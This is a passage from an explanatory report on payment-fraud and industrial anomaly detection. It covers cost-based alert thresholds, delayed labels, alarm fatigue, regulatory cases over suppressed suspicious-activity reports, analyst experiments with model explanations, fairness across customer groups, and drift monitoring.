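The rule also needs a true probability, and many models don't produce one. Banks often discard most genuine payments before training so that fraud is less rare in the training data. If a bank discards nine in ten, the odds of fraud in that data rise tenfold, and a payment with a real risk of 2% gets a score of about 17%. The bank has to correct for this before it applies the rule.

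L depends on who bears the loss. Customers in the European Economic Area (EEA) bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). If a bank counted only its own 15% of a £500 loss, L would be £75 and the cut-off would rise from 2% to about 12%. The UK has required firms to reimburse eligible scam victims since October 2024, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). If the sending bank bore half of the £500, its cut-off would be about 4%. A bank that minimises only its own costs will therefore protect customers less where the law makes them bear more of the loss, even though their risk is the same.

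Banks can also challenge a payment instead of allowing or blocking it. Suppose each challenge costs k and stops a share s of frauds, and a successful fraud loses L. Challenging a payment with fraud probability p is cheaper on average than allowing it when p > k / (sL). If k is 50p, s is one half and L is £500, a challenge is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 0.2%. A fingerprint check stops almost no authorised scams, so s is close to zero and no realistic probability of fraud justifies the check.

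The rule leaves out other costs and limits. It treats each payment separately, but UK Finance found that romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments, so stopping an early one may save much more than its own amount. An average C of £10 doesn't show the harm to a customer who can't pay the rent because a payment was wrongly blocked, or whether the model wrongly blocks some groups of customers more often. The rule also doesn't account for how many alerts investigators can handle. Ant's 0.5% limit instead fixes the number of interventions and lets the cut-off vary.

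### Late, missing and false labels

Someone whose card details have been stolen may not notice until the statement arrives weeks later. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases it recorded in 2025 probably began earlier. The UK reimbursement rules give victims 13 months to claim.

A bank that trains on last month's payments will therefore label some frauds as genuine, and the model will learn to let similar ones through. Waiting for the reports makes the labels more accurate, but fraudsters may have changed their methods by then. Late reports also affect tests. Han and colleagues counted outcomes recorded up to 25 October, only 11 days after their trial ended, so their final loss rates will be too low. The comparison between the three models can still be fair if disputes arrive equally late for all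 of them.

Blocked payments are harder to use for training because the bank usually never learns whether they were fraudulent. Suppose a bank blocks every payment over £5,000 to an account less than a week old. If it leaves these payments out of the next model's training data, that model has no examples of the pattern and may score it as safe. If it labels them all as fraud, the new model learns to repeat the old model's false alarms.

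One remedy is to let through a random sample of the payments the bank would otherwise block. If the sample is 1%, each payment in it can count as 100 in training. This gives unbiased training data, but the bank knowingly lets some frauds happen, and the customer may bear the loss. Ant's eight weeks of scoring payments without blocking them had the same benefit and drawback.

Many victims never report a fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of just over $12 billion in losses for 2024, but its *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) estimates losses of as much as $195.9 billion once under-reporting is included. Some victims tell their bank and not the government, so the gap in banks' own records may be smaller. Each fraud not reported to the bank stays in the training data as a genuine payment, and nobody counts it as a miss when they calculate recall.

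Some customers make a payment themselves and then dispute it as fraud to get the money back. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports that false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars in a survey, roughly double the share a year earlier. This figure includes only the false claims that somebody identified. If the bank accepts a false claim, the model learns to treat a customer's normal behaviour on their usual phone as a sign of fraud.

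### When the real customer sends the money

In an authorised payment scam, the customer pays from a phone the bank recognises, which makes the payment look safer, as in the boosted-tree example. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) points out that the customer may even confirm the payment in person at a branch.

How well a bank can respond depends on what the victim believes. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or builder, but a criminal supplies different account details. Checking the payee's name against the account, or showing a warning, can interrupt some of these payments. UK Finance groups these scams with impersonation scams, and their combined share of authorised fraud losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In investment, purchase and romance scams, the victim intends to pay the criminal, so the name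 matches and the victim tends to ignore warnings. Combined losses from these scams and advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays a fee to release a promised sum, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

These scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual. By the time the victim sends a large sum, the payee is no longer new and the customer's usual amount may have risen, so two of the four features in the earlier table are much less useful for detecting the fraud. Business accounts pose a similar problem because large payments are routine. These accounts suffered 68% of the losses from invoice scams.

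The receiving bank may have better evidence, for example that the account was opened recently and passes on money from strangers within minutes. The sending bank can use this evidence only if the receiving bank shares it. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, and mobile networks now send some banks live signals about possible scams. BioCatch, which sells behavioural monitoring, argues in the same report that how a customer uses an app can reveal manipulation even when the credentials are valid.

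A fraud alert doesn't help if nobody acts on it. PYMNTS describes a lawsuit over a $390,000 scam. The suit alleges that employees of the US bank PNC missed warning signs in transactions on two consecutive days. If a model flags the payment in such a case, that may count as a success for the model even though the customer still loses the money.

### How much fraud gets through

Scams are a small share of UK fraud cases but a large share of the losses. The averages in this table are UK Finance's loss figures divided by its case counts.

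| UK, 2025 | Losses | Change from 2024 | Cases | Average loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised fraud | £703.4 million | −5% | 3,814,128 | £184 |
| Authorised scams | £576.4 million | +19% | 248,070 | £2,323 |
| Total | £1,279.8 million | +4% | 4,062,198 | £315 |

The losses are gross, so they include money that banks later recovered or refunded. Victims of authorised scams got back £354.3 million, or about 61% of what they lost. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 attempted. An independent evaluation reported by Regulation Tomorrow found that the UK's scam policies reduced losses in their first year. UK Finance's rising total doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it covers more kinds of payment, including international ones, and counts old scams in the year they are confirmed.

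Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers. The European Banking Authority puts credit transfer losses at €2.2 billion. It also found that strong customer authentication, which requires extra proof of identity, is associated with lower fraud on card payments but has a less clear effect on transfers. That fits the growth of scams in which the customer completes the authentication.

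Payment fraud losses in Ireland rose by 27% to €179 million in 2025, and fraud affected about 1 in 10,000 payments, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). That rate is a tenth of the base rate in the invented example of 100,000 payments, so a model with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision below 1%. US consumers reported $15.9 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission's database in 2025. This total isn't comparable with the European ones because it comes from consumers' complaints about all kinds of fraud rather than from payment firms' records.

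### What public datasets can represent

Banks rarely publish payment records because the records contain private information and could help fraudsters. Researchers therefore rely on a few public datasets that leave out much of the fraud detection problem. One of the most widely used contains 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. To protect customers, the publishers replaced most of the fields with principal components. The data are real and fraud is realistically rare, but researchers cannot build a customer's history from two days of anonymous payments.

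In 2022, researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai released the Bank Account Fraud suite, a set of six synthetic datasets with a million rows each. The researchers trained a generative model on a real bank's records and added noise for privacy. The rows include the applicant's age, income and employment status. The datasets differ in their biases and in how the data change over time, so they are useful for testing whether a model treats groups unequally or gets worse from month to month.

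But each row is an application to open an account, not a payment. The data has no payees, transaction sequences or links between accounts, so researchers can't use the suite to measure what a sequence or graph model would add. It doesn't cover authorised scams either, since those involve established customers. About 1% of the applications are fraudulent, roughly 100 times the rate among Irish payments. Every row has a final label, so researchers have to simulate late or missing labels to study them.

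IBM's synthetic card data, with 24.4 million transactions, do include histories. On these data, the Ant model's recall among the top 0.5% of scores was 83.2%, compared with 29.8% in the live trial. The two tests used different data and different kinds of fraud, so the drop has no single cause. Still, a researcher who had only the synthetic result would have expected the model to miss about a sixth of the fraud, but it missed more than two-thirds in live use.

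## Alarm thresholds and human review

The threshold on a fraud model or an anomaly detector determines which cases people review. A low threshold produces more false alarms than they can handle, while a high one misses real cases. False alarms usually far outnumber true ones, as in the earlier example of 100,000 payments.

### Why most alerts are false

Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of N cases, bN are real, and the model flags RbN of them. It also flags F(1 − b)N of the normal cases. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

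P = Rb / (Rb + F(1 − b))

If a bank handles ten million payments a day and 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent, the rate in Ireland, a model with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate will flag 800 of the 1,000 frauds and 49,995 of the 9,999,000 genuine payments. Its precision is 800 / 50,795, or about 1.6%, which means roughly 62 false alerts for every true one.

Written as odds, the formula shows what would help:

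P / (1 − P) = (R / F) × b / (1 − b)

Here R/F is 160, so an alert multiplies the odds of fraud by 160, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0%. With recall unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.008% for half the alerts to be real.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks a plant once a second raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes, before neighbouring alarms are merged. False alarms tend to come in runs because each second's readings resemble the last. If the average run lasts ten seconds and the software treats each run as one alarm, the operator sees about nine a day. Running a separate detector for each of the 25 sensors in the SWaT testbed could produce 2,160 false alarms a day before merging. If a plant suffered one attack a year, a single detector would raise more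 than 31,000 unmerged false alarms for each real attack.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes at each operator's console during steady operation, and rates more than two in that time as poor. The target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. The figures, drawn from international standards and industry guidance, apply to large plants with a central control room, so smaller sites may need different ones. One of the underlying guides, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*, has a newer edition (2024).

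One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The single detector's 86 false alarms would use up 60% of that before any other equipment raised an alarm, and the 25 detectors would produce 15 times as many alarms as the limit allows. The IChemE guidance also defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. An anomaly detector often shows only that the plant looks unusual, so some of its alerts may belong in an engineer's queue instead of on the alarm panel.

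Average alarm rates can hide the worst periods. An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and lasts until the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood, or about seven hours a month.

In September 2022, a fire killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, control-room operators had faced an alarm flood of 3,712 alarms over nearly 12 hours, or about 52 every ten minutes shared among them. The board found that the alarms contributed to delays and errors in dealing with an overflow of naphtha, a flammable liquid. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the board later asked the International Society of Automation, which writes one of the alarm standards, to cover the number, length,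 alarm count and peak rate of floods. The refinery now measures floods daily and monthly, according to the CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025).

Alarm fatigue means that people stop responding to alarms because so many earlier ones didn't matter. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing on human factors, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored alarms. That rate averages only two or three every ten minutes, so fatigue can set in well below the rate of an alarm flood. The plant's alarms were ordinary process alarms rather than machine learning, and they were one cause of the accident among several. But operators who handle process alarms must also attend to those from any new detector.

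### Merrill Lynch and the cut-off of 20 points

A bank with too few investigators can raise the alert threshold until its staff can handle the number of alerts. In payment fraud, this is partly a business decision, since the bank can weigh losses against the cost of intervening. But in money-laundering monitoring, raising the threshold can break the law. US banks and brokers must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they have reason to suspect certain kinds of activity.

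On 29 June 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the broker Merrill Lynch for failing to file suspicious activity reports between April 2020 and September 2024. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), Merrill relied on Event Processor, software run by its parent company, Bank of America. The software collected alerts from automatic monitors and employees, combined related alerts into "Event Groups" and gave each group a risk score. Groups with 20 points or more became cases for investigation, but nobody investigated the rest for possible reports.

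A group's score could rise if more related events arrived. But once an event in an uninvestigated group was 13 months old, the software retired it, and the newer events formed a new group. The SEC doesn't explain how the software calculated scores. If, for example, each event had added six points and a new one had arrived every five months, a group would never have held more than three events or scored above 18.

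Merrill and Bank of America regularly tested samples of groups that had scored below 20. They estimated what share would lead to a report if someone investigated, a figure they called the "SAR Yield". Some of these groups had high yields, sometimes higher than those of groups that had scored 20 or more. The firms had such results by April 2020 but didn't lower the threshold until December 2023.

The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. It included large transfers in round amounts, cash transactions that customers appeared to have split to avoid reporting rules, and activity by people who had already been reported. The SEC says Merrill failed to file "numerous" reports but gives no count, while InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds. After lowering the threshold, the firms reviewed old groups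 again, and Merrill filed numerous late reports.

Merrill agreed to pay $7.5 million and accepted a censure and a cease-and-desist order, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the firm's third such case since 2017. An earlier one also involved a threshold. According to the SEC, a Bank of America company had applied a $25,000 minimum to certain reports for a decade when the law required $5,000.

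The 2026 order concerns risk-scoring software and never mentions machine learning or AI, so it isn't evidence that a trained model failed. But a bank that applies a cut-off to a model's scores runs the same risk, because its investigators never see what the cut-off excludes. The sampling results also point to a fault in the ranking. If some groups below 20 were more likely to need a report than some groups above it, the score ranked them in the wrong order. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fully fix this, because investigators would still spend time on weak cases with high scores while stronger cases waited or expired.

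### Sampling below the threshold

Merrill's sampling is a form of below-threshold testing, in which investigators examine a random sample of cases that scored too low for normal review. Suppose a bank investigates every group that scores 20 or more in a year and files 900 reports. Another 5,000 groups score from 15 to 19. Investigators examine 200 of these at random and find that 24, or 12%, need a report. The bank can then estimate that it missed about 600 reports in this band. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true number probably lies between 375 and 825.

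Before the test, the bank knew of no missed reports. It now estimates its recall at 900 out of 1,500, or 60%, and the true figure is lower if groups below 15 also contain suspicious activity. Sampling just below the cut-off helps a bank decide whether to lower it slightly, but it misses activity that scores close to zero, where a launderer who understands the rules would try to stay. A bank therefore needs to sample some cases from every range of scores.

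Reviewing a sample of cases just below the alarm threshold matters more for money laundering than for payment fraud, because laundering leaves no victim to tell the bank about a missed case. Plants can do the same by having engineers examine periods when a residual came close to the limit, but they will mostly find faults, because attacks are rare.

Testing alert thresholds is useless if the bank ignores the results. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank ran 22 automatic queries for suspicious transactions and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. From 2007, the bank sampled alerts just below the thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that about half of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank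 stopped the testing in April 2012.

The bank kept its caps on alerts so that it could employ fewer people. In 2012, it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An employee's notes recorded that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". Another rule prevented any account from generating a new alert within 90 days of the last one, however suspicious its activity. A review of just three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive.

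When the bank re-examined part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million, some of which it had missed for reasons other than the caps. FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty. It later imposed a $450,000 penalty on the bank's former chief operational risk officer, whose subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps, according to Banking Dive.

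Ant International's 0.5% limit on blocked payments, described earlier, is also a cap, but it restricted how often Ant interrupted its customers. U.S. Bank's cap determined how much suspicious activity went unreported. A bank with more alerts than its staff can review can hire more people, improve the ranking or use language models to sort the alerts first, but it can't judge how much crime there is by how many staff it has.

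### What fraud analysts do with scores and explanations

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less carefully because it is usually right. Alarm fatigue comes from a system that is usually wrong, but it also leads people to stop checking. At a precision of 1.6%, an investigator who cleared every alert without reading it would be right 98.4% of the time but would miss every fraud the model had caught.

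*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that bored workers will overlook the mistakes of mostly accurate AI, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Two experiments with professional fraud analysts give a better idea of how people use a model's output, although neither was designed to measure complacency.

Both used a large online retailer's real transactions and the same three analysts. The retailer's model scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approved purchases below 500 and rejected those above 617, while people reviewed those in between, where the model was least certain. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green.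 Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the lists.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the analysts were right. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work under more realistic conditions and measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. It also let the analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, and added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing useless ones such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

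| What the analysts saw | Accuracy (2021) | Seconds per decision (2021) | Revenue lost (2022) | Seconds per decision (2022) | Escalated (2022) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With a real explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 9.7–11.6% | 57.7–67.3 | 2.6–3.2% |
| With random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
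| With useless features | – | – | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to barely above chance. Explanations seemed to restore some of that accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The test was also artificial, because half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those reviewed in practice. Analysts used to the lower rate might well approve too many purchases in the test.

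The second experiment used the real fraud rate, and the score raised the analysts' accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, but approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time. Accuracy is misleading here because Amarasinghe and colleagues valued a missed fraud at three times the price of the purchase and a wrongly blocked sale at 0.8 times the price. If frauds and genuine purchases were the same size, approving every purchase would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, which is worse than the analysts did under any condition.

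Neither the score nor the explanations made a significant difference to lost revenue. Explanations slowed the analysts down, and sham ones worked about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts became more confident, feeling sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone, 24% with the score and up to 36% with an explanation. Asking analysts whether they like the explanations would therefore reveal little about whether the explanations help.

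The score's main benefit was speed. At 51.3 seconds each, the 50,795 daily alerts in the earlier example would occupy about 90 people for eight hours, compared with about 140 people at 79.2 seconds each.

The analysts caught about the same share of fraud with the score as without it (49.3% against 48.6%), so their faster decisions and fewer escalations may simply mean that they reached the same conclusions with less effort. These averages don't rule out complacency, however, because it causes errors in the cases where the score is wrong. A bank could test for it by adding purchases with known outcomes and deliberately misleading scores to the normal queue, then checking how many of those scores its analysts correct.

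Three analysts at one retailer are a narrow basis for conclusions about banks. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the later results. The explanations were generic lists, and the analysts said they would have preferred more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

The lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts and review decisions may shape claims about what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. An alert that a reviewer cleared in a few seconds could later become evidence against the bank.

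### Finding the manipulated sensor

A fraud analyst already has the transaction on the screen, so a list of the features behind an alert may add little. A plant operator gains more from such a list, because an alarm from a detector that monitors the whole plant doesn't show where the problem is. Attribution methods rank the signals by how much each contributed to the alarm. The simplest puts the signal with the largest residual first. Others, including SHAP and LEMNA, estimate how much each input influenced the model's error.

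Kravchik and Shabtai reported that a few of the largest residuals were enough to locate eight of ten SWaT attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested this on a much larger set of 156 manipulations from SWaT, the WADI water distribution testbed and a simulated chemical plant. The signal with the largest residual was the manipulated one in only 8% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector. The manipulated signal was missing from the top ten at least 28% of the time. For the neural detectors, it ranked on average 14% to 19% of the way down the list, or about seventh to tenth among SWaT's 51 signals. The more elaborate attribution methods did even worse when run at the moment of the alarm.

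Much of the difficulty in tracing an alarm to its cause comes from timing. In one SWaT attack, the researchers running the testbed falsified a chemical sensor's reading, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. One detector took more than 100 seconds to raise the alarm. By then, the plant's reaction to the false reading had moved many other signals away from their expected values, and the detector couldn't separate the cause from the consequences. An alarm in the first few seconds is also hard to trace, because most of the 50 seconds of data that the detector uses are still normal.

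Rankings improved when the data window began exactly when the attack did. With LEMNA and a convolutional network, the manipulated signal moved from about 25% of the way down the list to 11%. The rankings were about as good for attacks that the detector had missed. But an operator doesn't know when an attack began, so Fung and colleagues suggest using attribution after the event, when an engineer can try different start times on readings from the historian.

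Residuals were better than the other methods at finding manipulated sensors, but worse at finding manipulated actuators that move through a continuous range. Every method did poorly on small changes, and most did poorly on equipment that is either on or off. A weighted combination of three methods worked better than any of them alone, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) calls LIME, SHAP and LEMNA impractical for large water systems, arguing that they rate signals individually and neglect the interactions between sensors and actuators. It proposes a method built on those interactions.

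A list of suspect signals can be useful even if it sometimes leaves out the manipulated one. Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, some of whom complained that false alarms sent them on "wild goose chases". The participants rated the usefulness of hypothetical lists from 1 to 5. A list of ten signals scored 4.3 if it left out the manipulated one 5% of the time, 2.9 at 20% and 1.6 at 40%. A list of all 34 signals in the example, which would always include the manipulated one, scored 2.4. Seven people can't represent the industry, but their answers suggest that operators want a list that is short enough to check and rarely wrong. The best combination came closer to their "moderately useful" rating than to any higher one.

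### What wrongful blocking costs

In a bank, the customer bears part of the cost of a false alarm. Amarasinghe and colleagues give one of the few itemised estimates of what a false alarm costs, for the online retailer. They assumed that a wrongly blocked customer abandons the purchase half the time and leaves the retailer for good one time in ten. They valued a customer's future business at three times the current purchase. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase therefore costs the retailer an expected $50 now and $30 later.

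These are the retailer's losses and don't include the customer's. A customer whose card is declined in an online shop can often use another card, but one whose bank blocks a transfer may have no other way to pay, and can face a late fee or lose a house purchase. If the bank holds a payment for review and clears it within a minute, the harm is small. The harm from a given false positive rate therefore depends on what the bank does with an alert and how quickly its staff respond.

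At the 0.5% rate in the earlier example, a customer who makes one genuine payment a day would have a payment flagged almost twice a year on average. The alerts won't be evenly spread, because many of the things that raise a fraud score are lasting features of a person's life, such as an irregular income or frequent payments to new people. The model may therefore repeatedly flag payments from some customers and never flag payments from others.

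### How one threshold can burden groups unequally

Suppose the bank's ten million daily payments come from two groups of customers. Group B makes a tenth of the payments and includes many people who have recently arrived in the country. Their accounts have short histories, and they often send money to new payees, so their genuine payments tend to get higher scores. Fraud is equally common in both groups, and the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. The invented results, with false alerts rounded to the nearest thousand, are:

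| | Group A | Group B | All customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payments | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Frauds | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Frauds flagged | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 36,000 | 14,000 | 50,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The last column matches the earlier example, so a bank that looked only at its totals would see nothing unusual. But group B makes 10% of the payments and receives 28% of the false alerts. A genuine payment from group B is three and a half times as likely to trigger a false alert as one from group A. If alerts were independent, a customer making 100 genuine payments would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alert in group A and about a 76% chance in group B. The model catches 80% of the fraud in both groups, so group B gets no extra protection from its higher false alert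 rate.

The bank could set a higher threshold for group B to cut its false positive rate to 0.4%. That would spare customers in the group about 10,000 false alerts a day, but the model would miss more fraud against them. If recall fell to 65%, another 15 frauds a day would get through. Separate thresholds may also be unlawful if they depend on a characteristic such as ethnicity. Better evidence about these customers, such as a feature that recognises regular transfers to family abroad, could reduce false alerts without letting more fraud through.

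When fraud is more common in one group than in another, the bank can't make every error rate equal. Suppose recall is 80% and the false positive rate 0.5% in both groups, but fraud is twice as common in group B. By the formula at the start, precision would be about 1.6% in group A and 3.1% in group B. Equal precision would require different recall or different false positive rates. The bank therefore has to choose which inequality to accept. With unequal false positive rates, genuine customers in one group are wrongly flagged more often, and with unequal recall, one group is more exposed to fraud.

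Banks may struggle to measure these gaps because they often don't record the characteristics that define the groups and rarely learn whether blocked payments were fraudulent. Letting a random sample of those payments through would help, but the sample would need to include enough from the smaller group. A sample of 1,000 drawn from all flagged payments would contain only about 280 from group B.

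## Changing conditions, retraining and corrupted data

Banks and plants measure a model's recall and false positive rate on past data, and both measures can get worse once the equipment, customers or criminals change. Drift is a change in the data or the process after training that makes a model less accurate. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but that data may include faults, the effects of the model's own decisions, or values that an attacker has falsified.

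### New inputs and new meanings

Suppose the operator of the four-metre tank replaces a worn inlet pump with a stronger one, so that the level rises by 13 millimetres a minute when the pump runs, instead of 10. A detector trained on the old pump produces a residual whenever the new one runs, although nothing is wrong. An ageing sensor can have the same effect more gradually. If a bank starts blocking large payments to new payees, fraudsters may deliberately switch to several small ones, and a £90 payment that was almost certainly genuine last year becomes riskier.

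In these examples, the same input now means something different. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the right answer, the probability of the answer given the inputs, P(Y|X), has changed. Many researchers call this concept drift, and use "covariate shift" for a change only in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Other work, including the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), uses "concept drift" for both. Covariate shift might occur before Christmas, when twice as many customers send large payments to new payees. If 2% of those payments are fraudulent, as before, the fraud model's scores are still right, but investigators get twice as many alerts.

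A supervised fraud model estimates P(Y|X), so it can often cope with covariate shift. An anomaly detector learns which inputs are usual, so covariate shift alone can make it raise false alarms. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested both kinds of model on a public set of about 590,000 transactions, training on the first 60% and testing on four later periods. In every period, more than half of the 376 features had changed significantly. A supervised random forest lost no significant accuracy. An isolation forest, which uses no labels and flags payments that a few random splits can separate from the rest, fell from an F1 of 0.27 in the first test period to 0.20 in the last. Fraud also became slightly rarer, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

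### How far performance falls

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* describes a detector trained on the 2015 recording from the SWaT water testbed, with a threshold expected to produce about one false alarm every three hours. On attack-free data from 2017, the detector produced three or four false alarms an hour, many of them from the same few sensors.

The researchers tested two remedies on recordings from 2019. In one, they kept the 2015 model and reset its threshold using the 2017 data. In the other, they trained a new model on the 2017 data. Both kept false alarms down, but neither detected the attacks effectively. The evidence is thin because the 2019 recordings contain only 11 attacks on the physical process. Still, an operator who judged either update by its false alarms would have thought it had worked. The researchers suspect the testbed's configuration had changed, which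 a new threshold can't correct.

Fraud can change much faster than an industrial plant. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, replayed nine weeks of production payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The sample contained 38 to 90 frauds a week for the first seven weeks, then 235 in the eighth, including 206 from one coordinated burst of small payments. A periodically retrained boosted-tree model caught only 9.2 percentage points more of the burst than one that was never retrained. In the replay, outcomes became available after two weeks, so labels from the burst would have arrived in week ten, after the data ended. Of 55 high-value frauds, the retrained model caught about two fewer than the fixed one.

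A language model that compared each payment with the account's recent history caught 38.4 percentage points more of the burst than the fixed model, without any labelled examples of it. It also blocked slightly more payments, 6% compared with 5%. The comparison suggests that retraining more often is a poor defence against a week-long attack, and that the model needs inputs that make a new burst look unusual immediately.

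### How operators and banks notice drift

The quickest check compares current inputs with the training data. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If pᵢ is the share of training cases in band i and qᵢ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If payments over £500 rise from 10% to 20% of all payments, the population stability index (PSI), calculated over two bands split at £500, is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a minor shift and one above 0.25 a major shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) followed a loan model trained on 2008 data. The PSI of its scores rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018.

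The same work reports that the PSI of the inputs stayed below 0.07 on the fraud data that Ozechi used, where significance tests had found changes in most features. Both results can hold because, with 59,054 payments in each period, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter. A bank that retrained after every significant change would therefore retrain constantly. Input statistics can also miss the change that matters most. If 1 in 10,000 payments is fraudulent, every fraudster could adopt a new method and 99.99% of payments would look the same as before.

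Confirmed outcomes are more informative, but *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) notes that chargebacks can arrive months after a payment. This delay can make a failing model appear to work well. In the invented example below, the bank immediately confirms the frauds it catches, and a quarter of the victims of the frauds it misses report them within two weeks.

| Frauds in one week | Before drift | After drift |
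|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 800 | 600 |
| Missed, and reported within two weeks | 50 | 100 |
| Apparent recall after two weeks | 94% | 86% |
| True recall | 80% | 60% |

If the bank compares the new figure of 86% with the final figure of 80% for older weeks, it will conclude that the model has improved. It should compare figures calculated the same length of time after the weeks they cover. Even then, it will see a fall of 8 points when the real fall is 20.

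In a plant, nearly every reading is normal, so the number of alarms is a useful signal. If a threshold set to flag 1 reading in 1,000 starts flagging 1 in 100, something has changed. But the alarm count can't show that a detector has stopped recognising attacks.

Banks and plants can also run a shadow model in parallel, which scores live cases without affecting them. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a detector for fraudulent cheque deposits, proposes keeping a register of which versions are in production, in shadow or retired. If two versions increasingly disagree, reviewers can see where to look, but they can't tell from the disagreement alone which version is right.

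Banks need some labelled evidence. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that inputs, scores and old outcomes can't establish the current fraud rate unless the bank assumes a limit on how fast that rate changes. The proof compares two worlds in which all the data so far are identical, but every payment the bank is now approving is genuine in one and fraudulent in the other. The bank can't tell from its data which world it is in.

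Deng proposes auditing a random sample of automatic decisions and adding an allowance for the age of the results. Suppose a bank accepts at most 0.5% fraud among automatic approvals. It audits 1,000 of them and finds no fraud, which puts the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the bank assumes that the rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a week, the upper bound is 0.46% after eight weeks, and automatic approval can continue. After 12 weeks it is 0.54%, so people have to review the payments.

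Such audits require large samples when fraud is rare. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approvals are fraudulent, the bank would have to audit about 30,000 approvals and find no fraud. Deng simulated audits on three public datasets, assuming no drift. The method allowed automatic decisions in 67% to 84% of cases, but people had to review 24% to 46% of cases, including the audits.

### When to retrain, and on what

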